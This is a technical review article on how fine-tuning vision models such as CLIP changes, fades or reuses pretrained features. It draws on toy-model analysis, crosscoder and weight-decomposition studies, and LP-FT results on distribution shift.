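The terms have the following meanings, with all averages E[…] taken over the new task's data:

- βᵢ = E[y fᵢ] is the feature's contribution, which is positive if the feature tends to occur with high labels and negative if it tends to occur with negative ones.
- γⱼ = w · φⱼ is the alignment of feature j, or how strongly the output currently reads it.
- E[fᵢfⱼ] is the co-activation of features i and j, which is large if both are often strong in the same image.

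The bracket is the part of the error associated with feature i. β depends on the correct labels, and the sum depends on what the model already predicts. Because the bracket is multiplied by w, each step moves the vector directly towards or away from the head vector.

Suppose the label is simply the strength of a "beak" feature, and an "eye" feature often occurs with it. Let E[f²] be 1 for each feature, let their co-activation be 0.5, and let both alignments start at 0.2. The contributions are then 1 for the beak and 0.5 for the eye, and the first step is:

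beak: 1 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.7

eye: 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.2

The beak vector moves by 0.7ηw and the eye vector by 0.2ηw. The eye vector moves towards the head vector only because eyes tend to appear with beaks, since the label doesn't depend on eyes. Both vectors move in the same direction, so they may also overlap more.

This movement later reverses. When the beak's alignment has reached 0.9 and the eye's is still 0.2, the bracket for the beak is zero and the bracket for the eye is 0.5 − (0.45 + 0.2) = −0.15, so the eye vector moves away from the head vector. The error reaches zero when the beak's alignment is 1 and the eye's is 0, which leaves the eye vector perpendicular to w.

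The head vector w also changes, by a sum of the feature vectors weighted by the same bracketed terms, so the head and features move towards each other. Because the features' updates lie along w, a head that has not yet learned the task can push the features in unhelpful directions. This is the starting point of a theorem on feature distortion.

### Which features a new task disturbs

In this model, fine-tuning does not change a feature that never occurs in the new data. The feature's contribution and all its co-activations are zero, so its update is zero, whatever its vector is. For example, training on birds leaves the violin vector unchanged.

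A feature that plays the same role in both tasks is also fairly safe, because the new task reinforces it. Problems arise when the roles conflict. For example, a feature for dark spots might count towards "diseased" in a task on leaves and towards "healthy" in a task on ladybirds. Its contribution changes sign, so the bracketed term is large and the vector moves a long way, even though the network still has a use for the feature.

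Features that are active but uninformative have no such protection. Foliage, for example, appears behind many birds without indicating the species. Suppose plumage has the vector (1, 0), foliage has (0.8, 0.6), and the head has learned w = (1, 0) to read plumage. The output then also responds to foliage, which causes errors. Ignoring co-activation with other features, the update to the foliage vector is −ηγE[f²]w. This shrinks the vector's first coordinate until only (0, 0.6) is left, which reduces its length from 1 to 0.6 and removes its overlap with plumage. The network's growing use of plumage has weakened foliage because the two features overlapped and only plumage was useful. In a crowded layer, the foliage vector would move into directions that other features already occupy.

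Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can weaken even features absent from the fine-tuning data. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, a vector that receives no other updates would lose about 10% of its length over 10,000 steps. At ten times the learning rate, it would lose 63%. Gradient updates can offset this shrinkage for active, useful features, but a violin feature in a bird classifier gets no such updates.

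A head with more outputs can also disturb more features. With one head vector in a layer of m dimensions, an uninformative feature receives no update if it lies within the m − 1 dimensions perpendicular to that vector. With p head vectors, as few as m − p such dimensions remain. A head for 200 bird species on a 768-dimensional layer leaves at least 568, while a head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes could leave none.

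However, the number of outputs cannot be the main influence in practice, since CLIP forgot far less after fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on the ten handwritten digits. The share of active features that are also useful may matter more.

Depth adds a further risk. In a real network, a feature's vector in a late layer depends on the weights of all the earlier layers. These layers must change in a coordinated way to keep the vector's direction, but any one of them can shrink the vector. If each of six layers reduces a feature's strength by 10%, about 53% of the original strength is left. Masip and colleagues therefore conjecture that fading is the more common outcome in deep networks.

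### Testing the rule on known features

Masip and colleagues checked these predictions by training the feature-reader model on five regression tasks in a row. The model had to encode 80 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active in a random 10% of the inputs, and each task had five outputs of its own. They varied how many features the tasks shared and how similar the features' roles were, and measured how much performance dropped on old tasks. A forgetting score of 0 means no drop since the model learned the task, and 1 means a complete loss.

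| Features of the old task during later tasks | Forgetting score |
|---|---|
| Absent | Near 0 |
| All active, same role | 0.21 |
| All active, opposite role | 0.33 |
| All active, roughly no role | 0.36 |

The results agree with the gradient rule. Useless features fared slightly worse than those whose roles were reversed. The score of 0.21 for features with the same role came almost entirely from readout misalignment. Later tasks had lengthened the feature vectors by about 44%, so the old head vectors produced too strong a readout, but a newly trained probe showed almost no forgetting. CKA was also high because the directions had hardly changed.

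Rearrangement is more harmful for features with opposite roles. Their vectors had lengthened by a similar amount and their capacity had increased, yet even a newly trained probe lost 0.16. Masip and colleagues attribute this to a change in which features overlap. In a crowded layer, several features can overlap in a way that makes their errors cancel out for one task, and training on a later task can destroy that arrangement without weakening any single feature. Average capacity therefore only partly indicates what a network can still do.

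As predicted, adding outputs increased the loss of capacity when the tasks shared features. To test the effect of depth, Masip and colleagues added linear layers, which made the model deeper without letting it express anything new. When the tasks shared uninformative features, the deeper encoders lost nearly all the capacity of the old features. Even in the best case, where each task had separate features, the deeper models showed some forgetting, apparently because the vectors grew and the old head vectors no longer matched them. A feature that is absent from the new data can therefore still change if it depends on shared weights.

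Satellite images and photos of cars both contain edges, colours and textures. Fine-tuning on satellite images can change the model's features for these, and a car feature built from them can deteriorate as a result. This may explain why CLIP became worse at telling car models apart after fine-tuning on satellite images, even though those images contain no recognisable cars.

Another experiment with known features suggests that overlapping features are most likely to fade when their vectors are short. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a series of artificial tasks, tracked the length and overlap of every feature vector, and then fitted an equation for how fast each vector grew or shrank. Features with short vectors and much overlap faded fastest, especially soon after they first appeared in training. Features with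 long vectors lasted even when they overlapped heavily with others.

The capacity formula is consistent with this. A feature of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a neighbour of length 1 has a capacity of 0.8. If the feature shrinks to length 0.2 and the angle stays the same, its capacity falls to 0.14. However, Wasilewski and colleagues trained their networks with experience replay, which keeps mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning does not do this. The terms in their fitted equation also varied between runs, though the general pattern held.

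### A vision transformer trained on five pairs of classes

Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, with 6 layers and 128 numbers per token, on Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five tasks: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. The network learned the tasks one after another, with a separate head for each. Weight decay was off, so it could not have caused any fading.

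The researchers saved the model after each task and trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several models at once, on all five versions. Each dictionary entry has one vector per version, and comparing these vectors shows how the feature developed. For each task, they selected the five features with the highest product of contribution and alignment, which were features that predicted the labels well and that the head weighted heavily. Some of these had little to do with the objects: the most important feature for dogs and trucks responded to background areas, and other important ones responded to asphalt or grass. Images in later tasks also have backgrounds, so these features stayed active while their contributions changed, as in the harmful cases of the toy model.

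Accuracy on earlier tasks fell each time the network learned a new one. When Masip and colleagues scaled all feature vectors to the same length to isolate the effect of overlap, the features' capacity changed little, so growing overlap is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. The vectors lengthened while the network was learning the task that used them and mostly shortened afterwards, except after the second task, when they lengthened. The two tasks had similar classes (cats and cars, dogs and trucks) and used many features in similar ways.

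To test whether fading or readout misalignment had caused the loss of accuracy, Masip and colleagues built a repaired head for each old task by summing the current vectors of the task's five features, weighted by their original importance. If the vectors had only changed direction, the repaired head would have matched their new directions and restored the accuracy. It did for dogs and trucks but hardly helped with the other old tasks, so they concluded that fading was the main cause.

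The data support fading, but the repair test does not rule out misalignment. If all of a task's vectors had shrunk by half, the scores for its two classes would have shrunk together, and the prediction would usually have stayed the same. The damage must therefore involve uneven fading, or features that became weak relative to the rest of the layer. The repaired head also used only five dictionary entries per task, so it could miss information that the network encoded elsewhere.

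Filus and colleagues recovered more with a more flexible repair, a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. Their ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-10 in two groups of five classes, and ordinary training on the second group lowered its accuracy on the first from 93.3% to 66.9%. The map restored most, but not all, of the accuracy of a probe trained before the second group. The two studies used different architectures as well as different repairs, so they don't show that transformers lose more than CNNs. Training a new probe on each version of the transformer would show how much of its loss any linear readout could recover.

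In the two earlier layers of the transformer that Masip and colleagues examined, by contrast, feature vectors lengthened and capacity increased as the network learned new tasks. Previous research had mostly found that early layers were stable and that forgetting was concentrated near the output. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) also reports that the later stages of CNNs changed most, though those networks were trained with replay.

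A network first trained to distinguish dogs from trucks still has many general features to learn, and each new pair of classes helps it learn them, which may be one reason for the gain. A model pretrained on millions of photographs already has such features, so its early layers may have less to gain. Masip and colleagues also found features for flat surfaces such as floors in both a middle layer and the last one, so a feature that weakens near the output may remain in earlier layers.

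### One shared head for all the classes

Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment in a class-incremental setting, where a single head covers all the classes. Photographs of horses and birds then also serve as examples of what is not a dog or a truck. This adds a suppressive term to the update of every feature. With cross-entropy, each old class c contributes:

−η E[p_c fᵢ] w_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to the old class, and w_c is that class's head vector. The term pushes features that are active in the new images away from w_c. It is strong if the model often mistakes horses for dogs, and it almost disappears once p_c is close to zero. With squared error, the corresponding term depends on the raw score for the old class, so Masip and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may cause milder forgetting when the classes are easy to tell apart.

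With a shared head, vectors and alignments declined less sharply than with separate heads, but capacity was more sensitive to new tasks, even after the vectors were scaled to equal length. Overlap therefore seems to matter more with a shared head. Fine-tuning a pretrained classifier usually means replacing its old head with a new one, which is closer to the version with separate heads, where fading dominated. The suppressive term matters when someone adds new classes to an existing head and trains only on images of those classes.

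### From small models to a large pretrained one

This account provisionally assumes that each feature has a single direction. If representing a feature takes several dimensions, rotating or shrinking one vector describes only part of how that feature can change. Masip and colleagues also question whether a feature remains linear as it weakens.

In real networks, the measurements also depend on the dictionary, and Masip and colleagues did not test how much their results would change with a separately trained one. Their crosscoder had only 192 entries and combined a Top-k rule with a small L1 penalty on vector length. This penalty may have exaggerated the fading through the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues identified, but it is less likely to have produced fading where there was none.

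It is also uncertain whether an old task depends on the directions in a dictionary. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this indirectly with a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k. While the model learned ten tasks in a row, they penalised changes to its representation along a few directions. If dictionaries find the directions that matter, protecting those should preserve the most accuracy. On bird species, protecting the directions to which a sparse autoencoder was most sensitive gave a final accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 70.7% for random directions. On artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, the difference was only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, directions taken from the classifier's own weights gave 77.3%, compared with 76.1% for the dictionary's. Faber and colleagues point out that training a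 sparse autoencoder does not ensure that its directions match those an old task relies on.

The largest gap is between training on five small tasks and a single fine-tuning run. The number of updates is similar: Split CIFAR-10 involved about 7,900 per task, and Dorszewski and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 for their bird and blood-cell models. But the small transformer learned its features by telling two classes apart, while CLIP and DINOv2 learned theirs from hundreds of millions of images. Long vectors resisted fading in the experiments of Wasilewski and colleagues, so well-established features in a pretrained model may last longer. But a pretrained model probably also encodes many more features in each layer, which leaves less free space, and rare concepts may have short vectors.

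Comparing CLIP before and after fine-tuning on satellite images would be a good test, because the loss of probe accuracy is large and well documented. If this account is right, features that are active in satellite images but useless for classifying them will weaken more than features that are never active in them. To check, one could count how often each feature is active in the satellite images and compare the length of its vector in the two models.

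## Whether the weight changes reuse old features or build new ones

Fine-tuning can change a network's activations only by changing its weights, so comparing the weights before and after is another way to find out what happened to its features. The fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones are called the fine-tuning delta. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens and weakens existing features, the delta should follow directions that the pretrained weights already use, but if it builds new features, the delta should add directions they don't use.

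### Reading the weights of an attention head

Each ViT layer divides self-attention among several heads that work in parallel. CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is larger than the Base size, has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 1,024 numbers per token. If the rows of X are the tokens, the heads of one layer together add this to them:

A₁XM₁ + A₂XM₂ + … + A₁₆XM₁₆

The attention matrix A of each head determines how much information each token takes from every other token, and it depends on the image. The value-output matrix M determines what information the token takes. M is the product of two smaller weight matrices, value and output, and is the same for every image.

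Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, introduced SITH, a method that interprets M from the weights instead of from activations. It starts with a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far a token points along the reading direction uᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and writes it back along the direction vᵢ. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. A head in ViT-L/14 has at most 64 terms.

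To describe a writing direction in words, SITH uses CLIP's final projection to map it into the space that images share with text. It then searches a list of 1.35 million phrases for five whose text vectors have a weighted sum close to the direction. The search adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that match the part of the direction not yet covered and that resemble the ones already chosen. For the strongest direction of one head in the last layer, the phrases included "pink red" and "scarlet reds". For a head in the layer before, they included "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

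These descriptions partly reflect how the model behaves. Gentile and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds placed in front of the wrong habitat. A language model picked out the directions whose phrases concerned backgrounds or places, and setting their singular values to zero raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 72.0%. The descriptions fit less well in earlier layers, partly because few of the phrases name simple visual patterns.

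### Stable directions and a delta that matches the task

Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds and compared each head's writing directions before and after. They paired every old direction with a new one and combined the pairs into a single score:

similarity = √[ Σ(cᵢσᵢτᵢ)² / Σ(σᵢτᵢ)² ]

Here cᵢ is the absolute cosine similarity of a pair, and σᵢ and τᵢ are the old and new singular values. The directions stayed very stable on all three datasets, and they were also stable under LoRA, which trains only a low-rank addition to each weight matrix.

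The researchers then decomposed the change in each head's weights in the same way and asked a language model whether the phrases for each direction fitted the training data, and most did. The strongest directions for flowers had phrases such as "alpine flowers", and those for birds included "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". A few leading directions probably summarize a weight change fairly well, because *Model Merging* (2026), a study of how to combine fine-tuned models, reports that a small fraction of the directions reproduces what each layer does.

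Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights a stable set of features rather than learning entirely new ones. Their similarity score supports only part of this, since strong directions dominate it. Suppose a head has two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces the second with a completely new direction of the same strength. The score would still be above 0.9999, so it can miss a new feature that is weaker than the old ones. It also can't confirm that reweighting took place, because if the directions stay the same, the score is 1 whether their singular values change a lot or not at all.

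In language models, the strongest directions are not always so stable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) looked for "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned weights that resemble none of the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one among the ten strongest directions of a weight matrix, but LoRA often did.

The phrases that describe the delta also don't show whether a feature is old or new. A direction described as "alpine flowers" could strengthen something the head already wrote, or it could be new to that head. An experiment with financial charts gives some evidence on this.

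### What the chart experiment adds

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned the last six layers of ViT-L/14 to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic price charts, such as "double top". They kept the text encoder frozen and used its vectors for the chart descriptions as the classification targets. To interpret the weight change, they took each head's two strongest writing directions and counted the head as coherent if at least one matched a financial phrase. The phrase had to be selected from more than a thousand candidates, and the match had to be closer than those for 99.9% of random directions.

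By this test, 41 of the 96 attention heads were coherent. A similar search of the pretrained model had found only one candidate, which seemed to be about portraits of a person's head and shoulders, not the "head and shoulders" chart pattern. So the delta contained financial directions that had not been among the heads' leading directions before. But the delta was only about 1% of the size of the original value-output matrices, and the eight strongest directions of the full matrices spanned almost the same space before and after fine-tuning, with an overlap of 0.9993.

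The wording of the targets mattered a great deal. When Liao and colleagues trained on the same charts with generic phrases as targets, the loss fell from 0.527 to 0.037, but no head was coherent. This makes sense because the gradient pushes image vectors along the directions of the targets, which here come from the class names. A delta that reads as "flowers" after training on flower names may therefore reflect the targets more than which petals or leaves the network has learned to recognise.

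Along the financial directions, the fine-tuned heads' output was on average 28 times as strong as the weight change's contribution. This favours reuse, because the heads were already writing along those directions before fine-tuning. They may have been responding to different things in the image, though, as in the example of a violin direction reused for plumage.

### Undoing some updates, or keeping only those

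A readable delta need not matter to the model's accuracy. To test this, Liao and colleagues edited the fine-tuned models in two ways. Reversion resets one group of weights, C, to its pretrained values and keeps all the other updates. Retention keeps only the updates in C and resets the rest. If A is accuracy, the two measures are:

necessity(C) = A(fine-tuned) − A(C undone)

recovery(C) = [A(only C kept) − A(pretrained)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(pretrained)]

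Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the charts from 13.6% to 98.5%. Undoing the value-output updates left it at 98.5%, so their necessity was zero. These updates still had an effect, because keeping them alone gave an accuracy of 82.2%, for a recovery of (0.822 − 0.136) / (0.985 − 0.136) = 0.81.

Both results are possible because other updates can have the same effect. Suppose the correct class starts 1 point behind its closest rival, the value-output updates add 2 points to its lead, and the updates to the MLP (the two-layer network that processes each token separately) add 3. Either group is enough to put the correct class ahead, so undoing the other shrinks the lead without lowering accuracy. On the charts, undoing the value-output updates lowered the average lead from 7.6 to 6.1, and the lead also fell in every other setting.

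The other datasets were Flowers102, the EuroSAT satellite images and Aircraft, which covers 100 aircraft types. Liao and colleagues also repeated the Flowers102 experiment with the smaller ViT-B/16.

| Setting | Accuracy before and after | Cost of undoing value-output | Recovery, value-output only | Cost of undoing MLP | Recovery, MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.0 points | 0.81 | 1.4 points | 0.99 |
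| Flowers102 | 78.7% → 99.0% | 1.5 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| EuroSAT | 47.0% → 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 6.1 | 0.43 | 12.7 | 0.68 |
| Flowers102, ViT-B/16 | 69.7% → 97.4% | 3.0 | 0.44 | 12.4 | 0.81 |

The value-output updates alone recovered more than 0.25 in all five settings, although the researchers had expected 0.25 at most. The MLP updates recovered more than the value-output updates in every setting. Keeping only the updates to the layers' normalisation weights recovered nothing. This fits *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025), where models that kept only the updates to their linear layers did about as well as models that kept all their updates.

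Aircraft is the clearest exception to the pattern of spare capacity. Undoing the value-output updates lowers accuracy by 6.1 points, and neither group of updates alone comes close to the full gain. One likely reason is that the task is hard. The full model still gets a quarter of the images wrong, so many of its correct answers probably score only slightly above the alternatives. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model reaches 97.4% on flowers and still loses 12.4 points without its MLP updates.

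The two groups also corrected many of the same mistakes. On EuroSAT, each group alone corrected the same 81% of the images that the pretrained model had got wrong, compared with 25% on Aircraft. But the EuroSAT overlap was only 4.5 percentage points higher than expected if the two groups corrected images independently, and some images may be easier to correct than others.

### Random updates and removed directions

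In every setting, the updates to the value and output matrices recovered more of the improvement in cross-entropy loss than any random set of the same size. Liao and colleagues tested this by keeping a random sixth of the weight updates in each of the six layers, which is as many weights as the value and output matrices contain. They repeated this ten times per setting. On the charts, the random sets recovered 56% of the improvement on average, and the value-output updates recovered 75%. On Aircraft, the figures were 28% and 50%.

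The choice of weights therefore matters, but the random sets also did well. Keeping a random sixth of a matrix's updates is roughly like applying the whole update at a sixth of its strength, with some noise. If that recovers more than half of the improvement, the adaptation must be spread widely over the weights. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the random sets, because the value-output updates kept their full strength. Liao and colleagues did not scale up the random updates to compensate, and they note that the sets differ in total size.

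They also tested the directions identified using the text descriptions. Starting from a model with only the value-output updates, they removed these directions from the heads' output and, for comparison, removed random directions from the same heads. Removing the described directions did more damage in all five settings. The extra loss, as a fraction of the full fine-tuning gain, was 0.74 on EuroSAT, 0.37 on the charts, and 0.08 on Flowers102. Only EuroSAT met the researchers' own standard of losing at least half of what the value-output updates had recovered.

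This is evidence that the directions have an effect, but not that the delta alone is responsible, because removing a direction also removes everything the pretrained head wrote along it. On the charts, that was far more than fine-tuning had added. The labels were also not very precise. In the fully fine-tuned chart model, removing the directions labelled with a pattern did not selectively hurt that pattern for any of the six tested.

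### Why the weights can look stable while the activations change

These results seem to contradict those of Morelli and colleagues, who found that standard fine-tuning on ImageNet left CLIP's final activations with a CKA of 0.40 and an overlap of 0.19 in their active dictionary entries. Morelli and colleagues describe fine-tuning as overwriting the pretrained features, while Gentile and colleagues describe it as reweighting them.

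Both sets of measurements can be correct, because a small change in the weights can greatly change how a layer's outputs differ between images. Suppose a layer multiplies three features by 10, 0.2 and 0.2. The first feature has the same value in every photograph, while the other two vary independently and by equal amounts. Fine-tuning then raises the third multiplier from 0.2 to 1. This change is only 8% of the size of the weight matrix, and every direction stays the same, so the similarity score used for SITH stays at 1. But CKA subtracts each feature's average, which removes the constant feature, and the third feature now accounts for most of the remaining variation. CKA therefore drops to 0.73, although the layer has not gained or lost any features.

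Changes also build up from layer to layer, as they did in the gorilla study. SITH misses this build-up because it compares the weights of one head at a time. It also doesn't examine the MLPs, which accounted for more of the gain than the value-output weights did in all of Liao's settings.

The experiments themselves also differ in ways that could explain much of the conflict.

| | Gentile and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Morelli and colleagues |
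|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | Value and output weights of the last 4 layers | Last 6 layers | Whole image encoder and a linear head |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Training data | Flowers, pets or birds | Charts, flowers, satellite images or aircraft | ImageNet |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 3 to 5 | 10 |
| What they measured | Directions in the weights | Directions in the delta, accuracy after edits | Final activations |

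The learning rate is unlikely to be the main cause. Gentile and colleagues used the highest rate and still found stable directions, while Liao and Morelli used the same rate as each other. The amount of training is a more likely cause. At the reported batch sizes, the chart model received about 325 weight updates and the ImageNet model about 400,000. Over a run that long, the weight decay that Morelli and colleagues used would alone shrink a weight by nearly a fifth, whereas the chart weights changed by about 1% in total. Training the whole encoder also lets early changes accumulate. The ImageNet model's linear head was trainable too, so the head and the image vectors could drift together, while Liao's frozen text vectors held the image vectors in place.

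Adaptation seems to mostly reuse existing features, at least for ImageNet. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* compared CLIP with a version adapted by learned prompts, which leave all the original weights frozen, and counted the dictionary entries that were highly active for each class before and after. On ImageNet, about 11 entries per class stayed highly active, while an average of only 0.12 went from inactive to highly active. Results on Flowers102 were similar. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, 6.9 entries stayed highly active and 4.1 became so. Accuracy on the classes used for training rose by about 30 points on both Flowers102 and EuroSAT, so a large gain can occur with or without newly active entries.

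This suggests that unfamiliar kinds of images lead to more change, but the kinds in ImageNet are familiar to CLIP. The replacement that Morelli and colleagues measured on ImageNet probably came from how they trained the model rather than from what the task required. Their own comparison supports this, since the model reached 82.8% on ImageNet with the L2 penalty, which kept the arrangement of the images almost unchanged, and 81.3% with standard fine-tuning.

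Besides reweighting or replacing old features, fine-tuning can add new ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a small network, fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature missing from pretraining while the pretrained features stay intact. The number of examples this takes grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions, whereas training from scratch needs more examples the more features there are. The financial directions in the chart model could be such an addition, though the proof covers a much simpler network than CLIP.

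The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to apply SITH and a fixed dictionary to the same model at regular intervals during one long training run. If the activations diverge early while the weight directions stay stable, accumulated reweighting is the better explanation. If new directions become strong in the weights as training continues, the short experiments ended too soon to detect them.

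### The gain and the loss may lie in different weights

Liao and colleagues measured each edited model only on the task it had been trained for, so their results show which updates improve performance on that task but not which ones harm performance on others. For example, the value-output updates in the chart model could be unnecessary for reading charts and still cause most of what the model forgot about cars or textures.

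Reversion could also answer this question. One would fine-tune CLIP on satellite images, undo the value-output updates, and train a new probe on CIFAR-100. If much of the lost accuracy returned, those updates would be a cause of the forgetting. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes a similar test on language models, in which earlier researchers restored the models' pretrained behaviour by changing the singular values of the intruder dimensions that LoRA had created.

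## What specialisation gains and costs beyond the training data

Whether it matters that a bird classifier has lost its violin feature depends on how people will use the model. "Generalisation" can refer to three different abilities, and losing a feature can harm one without affecting the others.

| What is new | Example for a classifier of 200 bird species | Lost features that should matter |
|---|---|---|
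| Only the images | More photographs from the same collection | Those that distinguish the species in such photographs |
| The kind of image (distribution shift) | Drawings of the same species | Also those that training made little use of, such as bill shape where colour was enough |
| The task | Telling violins from cellos with a new head | Any that the new task needs, even if they never occur in bird photographs |

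### Accuracy on the task itself

People usually fine-tune a model to improve its accuracy on new images from the same task, and the gain can be large. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared linear probes with full fine-tuning for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on car models was 60.3% with a linear probe and 91.3% with fine-tuning, and accuracy on bird species was 55.4% and 76.2%. On cat and dog breeds, accuracy rose only from 92.0% to 93.1%, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

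Fine-tuned models can depend more on plentiful labelled images than linear probes do. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well satellite imagery models recognise critical infrastructure. When the training data was cut to 30%, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) fell by 27% for fine-tuned models and by 5% to 18% for linear probes, although the probes started with lower scores.

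Specialising can help even without new data. In *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, Malashin and Ilyukhin (2025) started with a small CNN of 2.5 million weights that classifies ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 67.5% accuracy. They divided the classes into five groups of 200 and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each group, using only images from the original training set. Each copy kept only the 200 rows of the original classification head for its own classes.

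On new images, the specialists averaged 77.5%. The original network averaged 75.7% when limited to the same 200 classes, so the 1.8-point gain came from the changed weights, not the shorter list of answers. Malashin and Ilyukhin also used the original network's first guess to choose which specialist would classify each image. This raised accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 67.5% to 69.1%.

The gain almost disappeared when the classes in a group were unrelated. In another experiment, Malashin and Ilyukhin compared three groups (animals, artefacts and a miscellaneous set of 80 classes) with random groups of the same sizes. They measured top-2 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class has one of the two highest scores, and report an average gain of 2 points for the related groups and 0.1 for the random ones. This is probably because trained networks mostly confuse related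 classes, such as two breeds of dog. Random grouping puts many of these pairs in different groups, so the specialist has fewer mistakes to correct.

Specialising in related classes doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. When Malashin and Ilyukhin specialised an object detector in each of 12 groups of objects, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.017 to 0.054 for 11 of the groups but by only 0.003 for food. They looked through the food images and found no explanation.

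The specialists also varied in how much they benefited from what the original network had learned about other classes. For the miscellaneous group, a specialist that started from the original weights beat the original network by 2.1 points, while one trained from scratch fell 2.1 points short of it. For animals, training from scratch worked slightly better, with a gain of 3.2 points compared with 2.8 when starting from the original weights.

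These results may not carry over to large pretrained models. Malashin and Ilyukhin deliberately chose a network too small to fit all its training images, so dropping classes could free capacity that the remaining ones needed. A larger network may have room for all the classes. A plot of the specialist's features showed that the dropped classes were much less clearly grouped than before, but the researchers did not report how accurately a new probe could still recognise them.

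### How a new head can distort old features

Malashin and Ilyukhin got worse specialist models when they replaced the old head with a randomly initialised one before fine-tuning. They think useful features in the encoder deteriorate while the new head is learning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had already proved that this can happen in a simple network and that it can increase errors under distribution shift.

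Their network has two linear layers. The encoder B turns an input x into features Bx, and the head v turns these into a prediction, v · Bx. For a squared error, the gradient with respect to the encoder is:

2 (prediction − y) v xᵀ

Each update to B is therefore a multiple of v xᵀ. If u is a direction perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and the update does not change Bu. So fine-tuning changes how the encoder responds to directions that occur in the training data and leaves its response to perpendicular directions unchanged. The same head is applied to both the changed and unchanged responses, but it adapts only to the changed ones.

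Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The feature therefore equals the correct answer before fine-tuning begins. The head multiplies the feature by a weight v, which starts at 0. In all the training images, x₂ is 0.

Training only the head raises v to 1, which makes the prediction correct for every image, including those where x₂ is not 0. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, while b₂ receives no updates and stays at 1. The fully fine-tuned network predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, so it fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21%.

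Stopping earlier would not help, because v would be even smaller. A lower learning rate would not help either. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so by the time v reached 1, b₁ would be 1.41 and predictions for the training images would be 41% too high.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with many inputs and features. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test images vary in directions missing from the training data, the error under distribution shift stays above a minimum throughout fine-tuning. This minimum is higher when the initial head is further from the ideal one. On new images from the training distribution, fine-tuning does better than training only the head because it can correct flaws in the pretrained features.

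### Training the head first

The proof suggests a remedy that Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning). LP-FT first trains the head on the frozen encoder, then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left and the encoder does not change. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect pretrained features, for which training the head alone would be enough.

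Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on six datasets and ten distribution shifts, using ResNet-50s for most datasets and CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. In one test, a network learned the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears.

| Method | Mean accuracy on new images of the same kind | Mean accuracy under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
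| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning by an average of 6.9 points under distribution shift, but the gap shrinks to 5.0 points without one dataset, DomainNet. On DomainNet, the networks learned from sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy on it, compared with 79.7% for training only the head.

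Full fine-tuning did better than training only the head on two test sets that closely imitate the original data. It also did better when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model, scoring 71% rather than 66% on unfamiliar kinds of animals. Both exceptions fit the theory, which assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the test data differ greatly from the training data.

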